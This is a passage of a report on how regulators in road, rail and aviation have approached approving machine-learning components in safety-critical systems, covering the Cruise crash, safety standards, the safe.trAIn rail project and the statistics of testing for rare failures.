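| May 2012 | Nevada licenses a Google car for testing with people on board |
| September 2014 | California's rules for testing with a safety driver take effect |
| April 2018 | California's rules for driverless testing and public use take effect |
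| October 2018 | Waymo receives California's first permit for driverless testing |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona |
| December 2020 | Nuro receives California's first permit for commercial use |
| June 2022 | California lets Cruise charge for driverless rides |
| August 2023 | California lets Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |

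A permit is weaker evidence of acceptance than a type approval. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews a company's statements about its vehicles, including their operating domain and test performance, but does not test the driving itself. Arizona required even less, essentially a written statement that the vehicle could obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system failed. Waymo's public service in 2020 shows that a state was willing to let a company take responsibility, but it does not show that any regulator had judged the company's evidence sufficient.

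### Cruise, October 2023

When nobody approves the software in advance, a regulator's main decision may come after someone is hurt. In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

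Engineers from the consultancy Exponent later examined the data for a law firm that Cruise had hired. They found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. One camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track her.

The regulators acted quickly:

- In mid-October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.
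- On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial use with immediate effect. It judged that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- On 26 October, Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the country.
- In November, it recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

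The DMV said Cruise had misrepresented the crash by first showing it a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. NHTSA also found that Cruise's written crash reports had left out the dragging, and Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

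The DMV could withdraw permission without deciding whether a learned component was to blame. It only needed to know what the car had done and whether it could trust the company's account. Arizona had done much the same in March 2018, when its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

This system depends on honest reporting. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated and driver-assistance systems. In 2026, it asked to renew the requirement for three years in a reduced form that it says focuses on the information most critical to safety.

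The Cruise crash also shows a limit of approval in advance. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, a test of 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles), the distance driven for Tesla's Dutch approval, would have had about a 1% to 11% chance of including one. The number of test miles needed to find such rare events became a separate technical objection.

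### Four standards and what they left open

Manufacturers in both systems follow voluntary industry standards. The ones that matter most for learned components appeared over thirteen years.

| Standard | Published | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | November 2011; revised December 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | January 2019 as a preliminary specification; June 2022 in full | Hazards that arise when nothing is faulty |
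| UL 4600 | April 2020 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and grades them from A to D, with D the most demanding. It is of little use if the neural network that interprets a car's camera images fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair at dusk while the camera and computer work and the code runs as written, because nothing has malfunctioned. The standard's software methods also rely on detailed written requirements, which a learned component lacks.

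ISO 21448 fills part of this gap by covering functions that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that might trigger a failure, such as dusk combined with an unusual outline, and reduce both known and undiscovered dangers. The standard covers machine learning only briefly, in a non-binding annex. It also leaves the manufacturer to justify when the search for unknown dangers has gone far enough.

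UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, requires the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists topics the argument must address, including whether the training data represent the operating domain. A manufacturer that had forgotten to include wheelchairs in its training data might notice while working through the list. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the network and does not prescribe how to test it, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same case.

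ISO/PAS 8800 is the first of the four to be written specifically for AI. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components and sets rules for deriving safety requirements, managing data, testing the model and monitoring it in use. A manufacturer could use it to trace the wheelchair failure to a gap in the data and show how it closed the gap. The manufacturer still has to choose an acceptable error rate and defend that choice. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

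The best date for milestone 4, the first industry standard, is December 2024. UL 4600, from April 2020, could also count because it addresses machine learning directly, though as one topic among many. On either date, road vehicles are ahead of aviation, whose joint standard is still a draft.

### Does approving the car mean accepting its networks?

There is a good case that approving a car means accepting the machine learning in it, because the authority accepts the behaviour of everything in the car. When it tests on a track how the car responds to another vehicle cutting in, it judges the system by its results, much as the FDA judged PAPNET. RDW almost certainly knew that Tesla's system was learned, since Tesla advertises it as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data" (quoted by Electrek). Regulations 157 and 171 also require the authority to audit the manufacturer's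 safety analysis, so approval depends on more than driving tests.

Type approval also covers a particular version of the software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that WP.29's working party on automated vehicles thought a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the type approval, and that the carmakers' association agreed. This treats the network as a frozen model and lets the authority review each such change.

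But the authorities themselves have suggested the answer is no. In March 2025, more than three years after Germany approved Drive Pilot, Britain and Germany told WP.29 that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. They said approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). A year later, Sweden's representative was still asking WP.29 to clarify how authorities should assess the use of AI.

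WP.29 has been slow to respond and has issued no final guidance on learned components. In June 2018 it deferred a paper on AI and vehicle regulations (GlobalAutoRegs). The carmakers' association presented a draft resolution with guidance on AI in September 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). In March 2025 WP.29 agreed to set up a working group on AI, and a year later it revised the group's terms of reference because the original one-year plan had been too ambitious.

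An approval can also succeed because the authority does not have to trust the network. Drive Pilot combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so another sensor may detect an obstacle that the camera network misses. Tesla's system relies on cameras, with the driver as backup. France and Germany's objections concerned speed and driver monitoring, and Tesla could meet them without showing anyone how its network works.

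*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends an approach between the two positions. Evaluators should examine each function that AI performs, such as understanding a scene or planning a path, as well as the vehicle's overall behaviour. They should keep changing the test scenarios so that manufacturers cannot tune their systems to a known set. The report adds that authorities will have trouble building the necessary skills because most experts work for private companies.

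If approving the vehicle is enough, acceptance may have begun years before Honda. In 2010, Volvo started selling a car that could brake for pedestrians by itself, using a radar and a camera. The camera's software came from Mobileye, whose engineers had published work in 2004 on pedestrian detectors trained from examples. Nobody checked the software's output before the car braked. As with AutoPap, the first unchecked output may have attracted little notice because the task was narrow.

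| Milestone | If approving the vehicle is enough | If the regulator must have examined the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First document on learned components | June 2018, UN forum | June 2018, UN forum |
| 2. First approval with a person checking | By late 2015, when RDW approved Tesla's Autopilot | Unknown; possibly April 2026, Tesla in the Netherlands |
| 3. First approval with nobody checking | November 2020, Honda; 2010 if emergency braking counts | None known |
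| 4. First industry standard | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| 5. First final rule or guidance | June 2020, Regulation 157 | None after at least 8 years and 5 months |
| 6. Routine approval | Already reached, date unknown | None known |

The June 2018 date is generous, since the forum deferred the paper instead of adopting it. The table covers only type approval because the United States has no federal approvals to list.

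The coding rules adopted earlier require using the right-hand column. It is also the better choice for forecasting an assurance regime, because an authority that has tested one car's behaviour has not necessarily learned how to judge the next network. The left-hand column shows how soon products containing learned components can reach the public. On the roads, they did so years before regulators agreed on how to assess them.

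## Rail: a standard that advised against AI, and research in place of approvals

Railways have neither the products that road vehicles have nor the pending applications that aviation has. No authority is known to have approved a learned component for a safety function on a train, and the industry's main software standard marks machine learning "not recommended". The standard may not be the cause, because the advice in its older versions was much narrower than its reputation suggests, and there is no public sign that a regulator has ever rejected an applicant.

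### What "not recommended" used to cover

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and the rail standards follow its approach. Tables in its software part grade techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

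The technique in that row is called "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Another part of the standard describes it as software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supervises equipment, using rules that engineers might derive from the specification. For example, a signalling computer could notice one of its channels drifting and work out how to keep running. The committee was wary of safety systems that improvise their own repairs, and was not considering neural networks that find people in camera images.

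EN 50128, the European rail software standard until 2023, had a row with the same name. That row was stricter, as it read "not recommended" at all four SILs and was neutral only for software below SIL 1.

People who quote these entries tend to drop the words "fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, presents the row as advice against using AI at all above SIL 1. It then treats a clause about AI supporting "supervisory actions" as a hopeful sign, although that clause only describes the technique listed in the row. Milburn and Erskine (2019) apply the same entry to AI that drives trains, controls signals or schedules maintenance.

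"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Under IEC 61508, a developer may use such a technique after explaining the reasons in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

### The 2023 standard names machine learning

On 30 October 2023, CENELEC approved EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), which supersedes both EN 50128 and a companion standard for software on board trains. The row is now called "Artificial intelligence and machine learning". *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a report by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, reproduces its ratings, which are "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 and neutral at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. The broad reading is therefore about right for the new standard, though it was wrong for the old ones.

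The standard advises against AI but does not ban it, although Critical Software's *AI in railway software*, a page promoting a white paper, claims that the table "prohibits" machine learning at any SIL. Röhrig explains that a developer can depart from the advice with a justification specific to the application. This is a lot of work, and a learned component would also miss many of the standard's other requirements, which call for activities and documents that training does not produce. The developer would have to use other measures and prove that each is effective enough for the SIL, because no ready-made set exists. Thomas and Conrad (2025) add in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the standard gives no guidance on when AI may be used or how to certify it.

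CENELEC's draft amendment *Railway Applications*, circulated in April 2026, would leave the advice against AI in place. It is meant to clear up "misunderstandings" about AI without changing any technical requirement. The main clarification is that the table applies to software that runs on the train or in the signalling system, and not directly to tools that help engineers write code or tests, including generative AI. The committee left the requirements unchanged because methods for verifying machine learning are immature. Comments closed on 26 June, and publication is planned for April 2027.

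ISO/IEC TR 5469, which appeared in January 2024, deals with AI and functional safety across industries. It classifies an AI system by its role, such as making a safety decision, informing one or helping engineers build the product. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards fall short, but developers can identify extra methods that would fill the gap.
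- Class III: nobody can yet identify such methods.

The technical report gives engineers and assessors a common vocabulary, but it contains no requirements, so an applicant cannot comply with it. ISO and IEC plan to supply requirements in a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### The French authority's conditions

France's rail safety authority, the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF), set out its conditions for authorising machine learning in a document dated 23 October 2023, a week before CENELEC approved EN 50716. The document, which appeared in English in September 2024, is the earliest known by a rail regulator devoted to learned components, so it counts as milestone 1. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, an undated conference paper by EPSF staff (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues), sets out the same requirements, so the authority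 may have made them public slightly earlier.

In the foreword, EPSF writes that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning" and wants to inform a debate. The document gives the authority's position and is neither a rule nor final guidance.

EPSF authorises whole vehicles and fixed installations, never a component alone, so it starts from what the train does with a network's output. In its example, the train makes an emergency stop if its camera system reports a person, animal, tree or rock ahead. If the system reports smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill them. The applicant has to prove the accuracy of two outputs, "no obstacle" and "smoke", and the network's overall score matters much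 less.

The authority sets four requirements:

- **Accuracy.** The applicant must determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated operating domain.
- **Monitoring.** Someone must check that this accuracy lasts as sensors age and the railway changes, for example when a new type of signal gantry appears.
- **Reproducibility.** After an accident, investigators must be able to replay what the system did. For now EPSF takes this to require a frozen model and a secure recording of its inputs.
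- **Human scrutiny.** Operators and investigators need the skills and tools to judge the output critically.

EPSF lists sixteen open questions alongside these requirements. They include how an applicant could show that training images represent the real line, how many tests would be enough, and even whether freezing the model is necessary and sufficient. EPSF puts off the harder case of a network that makes the driving decision itself.

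EPSF also notes that human checking of an advisory system protects against false warnings but not against missed defects. A maintenance engineer can reject a false warning of a cracked rail, but has no warning to review if the system misses a crack.

A 2013 European regulation sets the numerical target. A function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident should fail at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous running. An applicant may use a less demanding target after showing that it maintains the existing level of safety. Without that exception, a learned obstacle detector would have little chance of approval.

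### Why driverless metros are no precedent

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s in cities such as Kobe and Lille, so they seem the obvious comparison for a driverless regional train.

But fully automatic metros do not need machine vision. Boucault and colleagues explain that they depend on special equipment in the train and the track, which exchanges messages about where the train may go. The software follows rules that engineers wrote and inspectors can check, and tunnels, fences or platform doors keep most people and objects off the line. An autonomous train is meant to run on existing track, where it has to read lineside signals and detect obstacles such as fallen trees. Thomas and Conrad conclude that only selected safety objectives carry over from metros to autonomous trains.

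Driverless trains also run outside tunnels. Rio Tinto uses them to carry ore in Western Australia, but through thinly populated country. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a conference talk by a Siemens engineer, includes those trains in a chart of existing rail automation and labels the region for highly automated trains in open surroundings "No product available today".

The rail industry grades automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, the train starts and stops itself but a driver watches the line. At grade 3 there is no driver, and at grade 4 the train needs no staff on board. On open lines, trains at grades 3 and 4 need another way to detect what a driver would have seen.

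### safe.trAIn: a safety case for a train that does not exist yet

The largest public attempt to justify such a replacement was the German project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) gives its budget as €23 million, part of it from the German government. The partners included Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, the standards body DIN, and three TÜV companies, which carry out safety assessments. Röhrig's list of partners includes no approval authority.

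*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a project to build a prototype and outline a safety case, with most testing in simulation. The team never planned a finished product or a complete safety case. The system had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger passengers. The team reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found that for most of them there was too little practical experience to say how they would apply at a given safety integrity level (SIL).

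With no code of practice and no comparable driverless train, the project took the human driver as its reference and aimed to be "overall as good as driver". A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the team measured failures per obstacle instead of per hour. The target was to miss no more than 1%:

missed obstacles / all obstacles ≤ 0.01

In IEC 61508, SIL 2 for a rarely needed function means failing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times, so the 1% target is at the lenient end of SIL 2. A train that ran around the clock, met one obstacle a year and missed 1% of them would miss one a century, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is roughly a thousand times more lenient than the European figure for catastrophic failures. The comparison with the driver justifies the difference.

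Nobody has established how well train drivers perform. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study finding that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. The figure does not translate directly into a detection rate, because a driver may see an obstacle in time to brake but too late to stop. It does suggest that authorities could accept a lower target if they and the public are willing to judge the machine by how drivers actually perform. Other analyses have put the requirement for individual driving functions at SIL 1 or higher, reaching SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

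The SIL a function needs also depends on the rest of the train. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU research programme Europe's Rail, takes account of existing protections, such as the independent system that stops a train from speeding, before assigning a SIL to the automatic driving functions. Thomas and Conrad think a learned component could reach basic integrity, or perhaps SIL 1, by itself, and that anything higher needs other components to catch its mistakes.

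The safe.trAIn safety case had five parts. The developers would follow a development process suited to machine learning, combine different sensors and detectors (some without AI), have experts check that the system reached correct results for the right reasons, test on real and simulated data, and monitor the train in service. To organise the evidence, they listed 22 ways machine learning can undermine safety, such as wrong labels in the training data. For each one, they tried to define a verifiable requirement and a measurement to check it with.

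Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the project could not show it had dealt with four of the 22:

- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in rare situations
- the model's uncertainty about its own output
- changes in the input data over time

They dismissed a fifth as irrelevant because the obstacles will not change much: "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". Suitable methods exist for most of the others, but this falls short of proving the detector safe.

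### What the assessors found missing

In their final report, Meller and colleagues write that the TÜV companies found the general approach plausible, allowing for the prototype stage, and that the work lays a basis for approving a driverless regional train. In their own final reports, the TÜV companies agree about the approach but are much more critical of the results. Those reports are the better guide to how far away an approval is.

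TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres, and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. Röhrig found the detection performance insufficient for the intended use and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The team had not adequately justified its pass marks. Its heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the network, left too much to the viewer's interpretation. It was unclear whether the tests represented real operation or whether combining the detectors improved the result. Nobody had examined the software tools used for training, though an error in them could reach the product unnoticed.

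Röhrig also describes a "section 2½" that the project added to the standard safety report. It covers dangerous mistakes by a learned detector that testers have found but developers cannot remove, because retraining to fix one may cause others. These mistakes did not fit in the section that shows the system works as specified, or in the next, which covers what happens when something breaks.

Both TÜV companies conclude that assessing such a system depends less on checking conformity with rules and more on the assessor's expert judgement. Röhrig adds that the method was too specific to this case to standardise, so later applicants will need to build their own arguments. The 2026 rules for automated road vehicles also shift towards judgement, but regulators in that field have adopted a common framework.

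The project produced two published specifications. DIN's *safe.trAIn* lists one on terminology, from March 2025. The other covers how to describe a railway operating domain. Neither explains how an applicant can show that a neural network is safe.

### The record so far

Röhrig wrote in September 2025 that TÜV Rheinland knew of no obstacle detector, at any integrity level, that fully takes over the driver's task. A supplier outside Germany, or one that makes warning systems for trams, may hold a certificate that German reports would not mention, so the correct entry is "none known" and the case is censored.

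| Milestone | Rail, as of 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. First document on learned components | October 2023, France |
| 2. First approval with a person checking | None known |
| 3. First approval with nobody checking | None known after at least 3 years and 1 month |
| 4. First industry standard | None; EN 50716 names machine learning but offers no method |
| 5. First final rule or guidance | None known after at least 3 years and 1 month |
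| 6. Routine approval | None known |

Milestone 2 is the least certain entry. Software that looks for cracks in rails would be a candidate, but authorities do not authorise such equipment separately, so its approval could have left no public record.

The wait is longer if counted from a demonstration. In September 2018 Siemens showed a self-driving tram in Potsdam that detected pedestrians, vehicles and tram signals. If learned software did part of the detection, the wait has lasted more than eight years.

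### Cautious regulators or absent applicants?

There is good evidence that caution has affected the rail industry. Röhrig thinks EN 50716 reinforced its reservations about machine learning. Engineers have also been designing systems that avoid or limit its use. According to Meller and colleagues, AutomatedTrain, a later German project in which Siemens Mobility takes part, uses no AI for detecting obstacles. They add that ARTE, another German project, relies mainly on deterministic methods for its safety functions. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes ARTE as a way to retrofit existing trains with signal and obstacle detection.

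These choices may have a simpler explanation, though. AutomatedTrain moves trains between their sidings and the stations where they enter service. This is probably easier than running a regional service, so conventional methods may be enough. A Siemens executive told Global Railway Review that the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible, but it has not yet been approved.

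The lack of approvals may reflect a lack of applicants, partly because the financial incentive is weak. A train driver's wage is spread over hundreds of passengers, so removing the driver saves less per passenger than it does in a taxi. An approved obstacle detector would not be enough to remove the driver, because the railway would also need a remote control centre, detailed digital maps and a way to handle emergencies without staff on board. Authorities also approve whole vehicles, so a company that makes only the detector cannot get it authorised separately and has to persuade a train maker to take the risk.

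This explanation was stronger ten years ago than it is now. Meller and colleagues report more customer enquiries and tenders for driverless regional trains, and expect German railways to be several thousand drivers short as older drivers retire. Siemens filed 25 patents during safe.trAIn, which suggests it sees a market.

Neither explanation is needed to account for the past few years, because the best-documented detector did not work well enough. It fell short of its required range, so even an authority with no reservations about machine learning would have had to reject it. Caution has probably discouraged some investment, and a clear method would help the next applicant, but in no known case has a regulator delayed a detector that was ready. The years without a rail approval are therefore weak evidence about how long a regulator would take to judge a working product.

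## The technical objections that caused delay, and what settled them

The safe.trAIn detector fell short of its required range, but a detector that met every target would still have faced technical objections. Regulators in each industry have raised much the same six, and they now have at least partial answers to five. The sixth is that nobody can test a component for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. That limit explains more than the other objections do about which industries moved first and where they stopped.

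### No written specification

Inspectors judge ordinary software against written requirements, but nobody can write detailed ones for recognising an aircraft in a picture. Aviation regulators now ask instead for an operating domain defined in measurable terms, such as altitude, visibility and the height of the sun, and for a set of requirements for the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the data requirements as covering completeness, accuracy and correct labels. An inspector cannot look up what a network has learned about gliders, but can check whether the training images include gliders seen against snow under a low sun.

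Developers cannot check every combination of conditions. An operating domain with ten conditions, each divided into four bands, has more than a million combinations. One compromise is to cover all 720 pairs of bands from different conditions. This can still leave a combination of three uncovered, such as a glider, snow and a low sun.

EASA started a search for better methods, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. A team from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it and reported in May 2024. EASA's summary of their results, *MLEAP* (Machine Learning Application Approval), reports that more than 15 factors affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools the team tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and experts had to interpret all the results.

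Part of the difficulty is fundamental, because measuring completeness requires knowing everything the system could meet and how often. Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If one image in 100,000 shows a parachute, a representative set of a million images contains about ten, which is probably too few to learn from. The developer has to add more, which makes the set less representative.

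Regulators have decided what developers must document, but they still rely on experts to judge whether the data are good enough. The FDA avoided most of this problem because it could compare a device's outputs with known diagnoses in a sample of the intended patients.

### No traceability or meaningful coverage

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, and a single test image can run all of its code, so regulators needed another way to check how the developer had built the network. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which requires the developer to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, including on new and slightly altered inputs.

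Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to its code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. The first V ends with a trained model that works on the developer's computers, and the second puts that model into the product and tests it again. Cima and colleagues set out the steps, which might look like this for the aircraft detector:

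1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the whole system must do and give the network its share, for example finding a light aircraft at 3 kilometres in 95% of images.
2. **Data management.** The developer collects images from flights, labels the aircraft in them and divides them into three sets: one for training, one for comparing candidate models (the validation set) and one for the final test.
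3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the developer chooses the performance measures, the types of network to try, the rule for selecting one, and the computers and software to use.
4. **Training.** The developer trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set, adjusts them and repeats until one model is clearly best.
5. **Learning process verification.** The developer runs that model on the test set, estimates how it will perform on new images and studies its failures. Safety engineers use the results in their analysis of the whole system.
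6. **Implementation.** The aircraft's computer usually differs from the training computer, so the developer converts the model to run on it, perhaps by storing each weight with fewer digits.
7. **Inference model verification.** "Inference" means running a trained model. The developer checks speed and memory use on the aircraft's computer and confirms that the conversion has not reduced accuracy.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers check that the developer used the right data at every step and that the data match the requirements.
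9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from step 1, as they would for any other equipment.

The records provide a different kind of traceability by connecting each version of the model to its training runs and to the original images. If the detector misses white gliders against cloud, an engineer can check whether the training set contained any and whether they were labeled correctly. Coverage then means how much of the operating domain the data represent.

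EASA built its concept papers around this process, and the joint committee did the same with its draft standard, so the method is close to settled for levels C and D. It is less clear that the method is sufficient, since a developer can follow every step and still produce a poor model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for how far a development method's record justifies trust in its next product. If all *n* products so far have been reliable enough, and an assessor has no other information, the chance that the next one will be is

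(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After ten successes, the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 12. Learning assurance has not yet led to any known approval for a civil aircraft.

### Behaviour on unseen inputs

A network that performs perfectly on its training images may have memorised them. Regulators therefore want evidence about images that the network has never processed, and the simplest source is a test set that played no part in training. Statisticians can also calculate a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model's true error rate could be than its measured one. A standard textbook version, which holds with 95% confidence, is

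true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √((ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*).

Here *n* is the number of images and *N* is the number of models the developer could have ended up with by using those images. For a final test of one frozen model, *N* is 1. For training, *N* is the number of networks that training could have produced. If each weight takes 8 bits of memory, a network with a million weights has 2 to the power of 8 million possible versions.

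| How the developer uses the images | Number of images | Margin above the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final test of one frozen model | 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Picking the best of 100 models | 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| Training a network with 1,000 weights | 1 million | 5.3 points |
| Training a network with a million weights | 1 million | 167 points |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a margin of 167 points is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 28 billion training images. The formula is so loose because it allows for the worst possible network, although training tends to find much better ones. Researchers have developed tighter bounds that account for this, and the MLEAP team tried several. Some gave precise limits for moderately sized networks, but the results were inconclusive for deep networks, the kind that interpret images. Some measures based on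 the size of the weights gave better scores to networks that did worse on new data.

The margin for a final test is small enough to be useful, but it holds only if the images are a random sample of what the system will meet. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a million frames from 100 flights may provide little more information than a few hundred independent images. The result is also an average, so a detector that is right 99% of the time could still fail whenever the sun is low. The MLEAP team likewise warned that a figure such as 95% accuracy doesn't show where the 5% of errors occur.

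Robustness checks test whether a small change to an input alters the answer. Testers add noise, blur an image or darken it slightly, as Pei and colleagues did with the road image that sent a car into the guardrail. With enough computing power, they can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. The MLEAP team found that most such proofs are local, meaning they hold only for inputs close to the one examined, so a proof about one photograph of a glider does not cover another photograph.

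An independent test set is enough to settle this objection where the regulator can tolerate one error in every hundred or thousand cases. The MLEAP project did not find a general way to guarantee much lower error rates for deep networks, though EASA (2024) expects the project's findings to support its rule-making and the joint standard.

### Updates after approval

Regulators would not accept a component that changed after they had examined it. They accept frozen models, and they generally expect new evidence for a retrained one if the change could affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, a developer that changes the computer or development software used with the model must also work out which parts of the original evidence still apply.

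An engineer who corrects an ordinary program changes a few lines and can usually work out which other parts depend on them. Retraining can alter every weight at once, so teaching the detector to find white gliders may cause it to miss grey ones. Even in ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make a program, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in the corrected version is to run it for a long time without a failure. The old version's hours in service are weaker evidence about the new one.

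Repeating the original tests on each new version helps, but less each time. Whenever the developer uses the results to decide what to change, the test set becomes more like a validation set, and *N* in the formula grows. The developer needs fresh test images to avoid this.

The FDA's change control plans largely settle the objection for medical devices by fixing the permitted changes and the tests in advance. Aviation regulators have no equivalent for learned components yet. How to accept models that keep learning in service remains unsettled in all four industries. The process the MLEAP team recommended assumes that training ends before use.

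### Explanation to users and investigators

EASA distinguishes between the explanations that users need and those that engineers and inspectors need. A pilot may have seconds to decide whether to trust a warning, and a box drawn around the detected aircraft may be enough because it shows where to look. An accident investigator, by contrast, has months to find the cause. Engineers need to find the causes of errors and often use heat maps, but TÜV Rheinland found these too open to interpretation in safe.trAIn. Cima and colleagues add that different groups use "explainability" in conflicting ways.

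EASA accepts that it may be impossible to explain a network fully. In that case, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

Recorded data can give investigators much of what they would want from an explanation of the model. They can replay what a frozen model did, as the French rail authority wants. If a network missed an aircraft in a recorded image with glare, they can also remove the glare and run the network again to see whether it finds the aircraft. The engineers who studied the Cruise crash established from the car's data that its software had misclassified the collision, without having to interpret individual weights.

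Recording and replay largely settle this objection for investigators. How much explanation users need still depends on the product, because a person who can check an output against the outside world needs less than one who cannot. Of the five objections, this one has probably caused the least delay. The FDA approved PAPNET in 1995 on its measured results, and a technician could judge the cells it selected without knowing why the network had selected them.

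### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than

3 / *n* failures per hour.

A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*, so the test would have to be more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

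The table applies the formula to the failure rates that regulators commonly associate with each criticality level on large passenger aircraft.

| Level and effect of failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| C, major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
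| B, hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| A, catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The level A figure seems reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

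Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the level A rate. At that rate, testing one unit until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 units at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

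Butler and Finelli also looked at whether developers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from a programming experiment, they estimated that one program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that an assessor who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify 50% confidence in the next thousand hours, and little confidence in the next million.

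In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' fatality rate equaled the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

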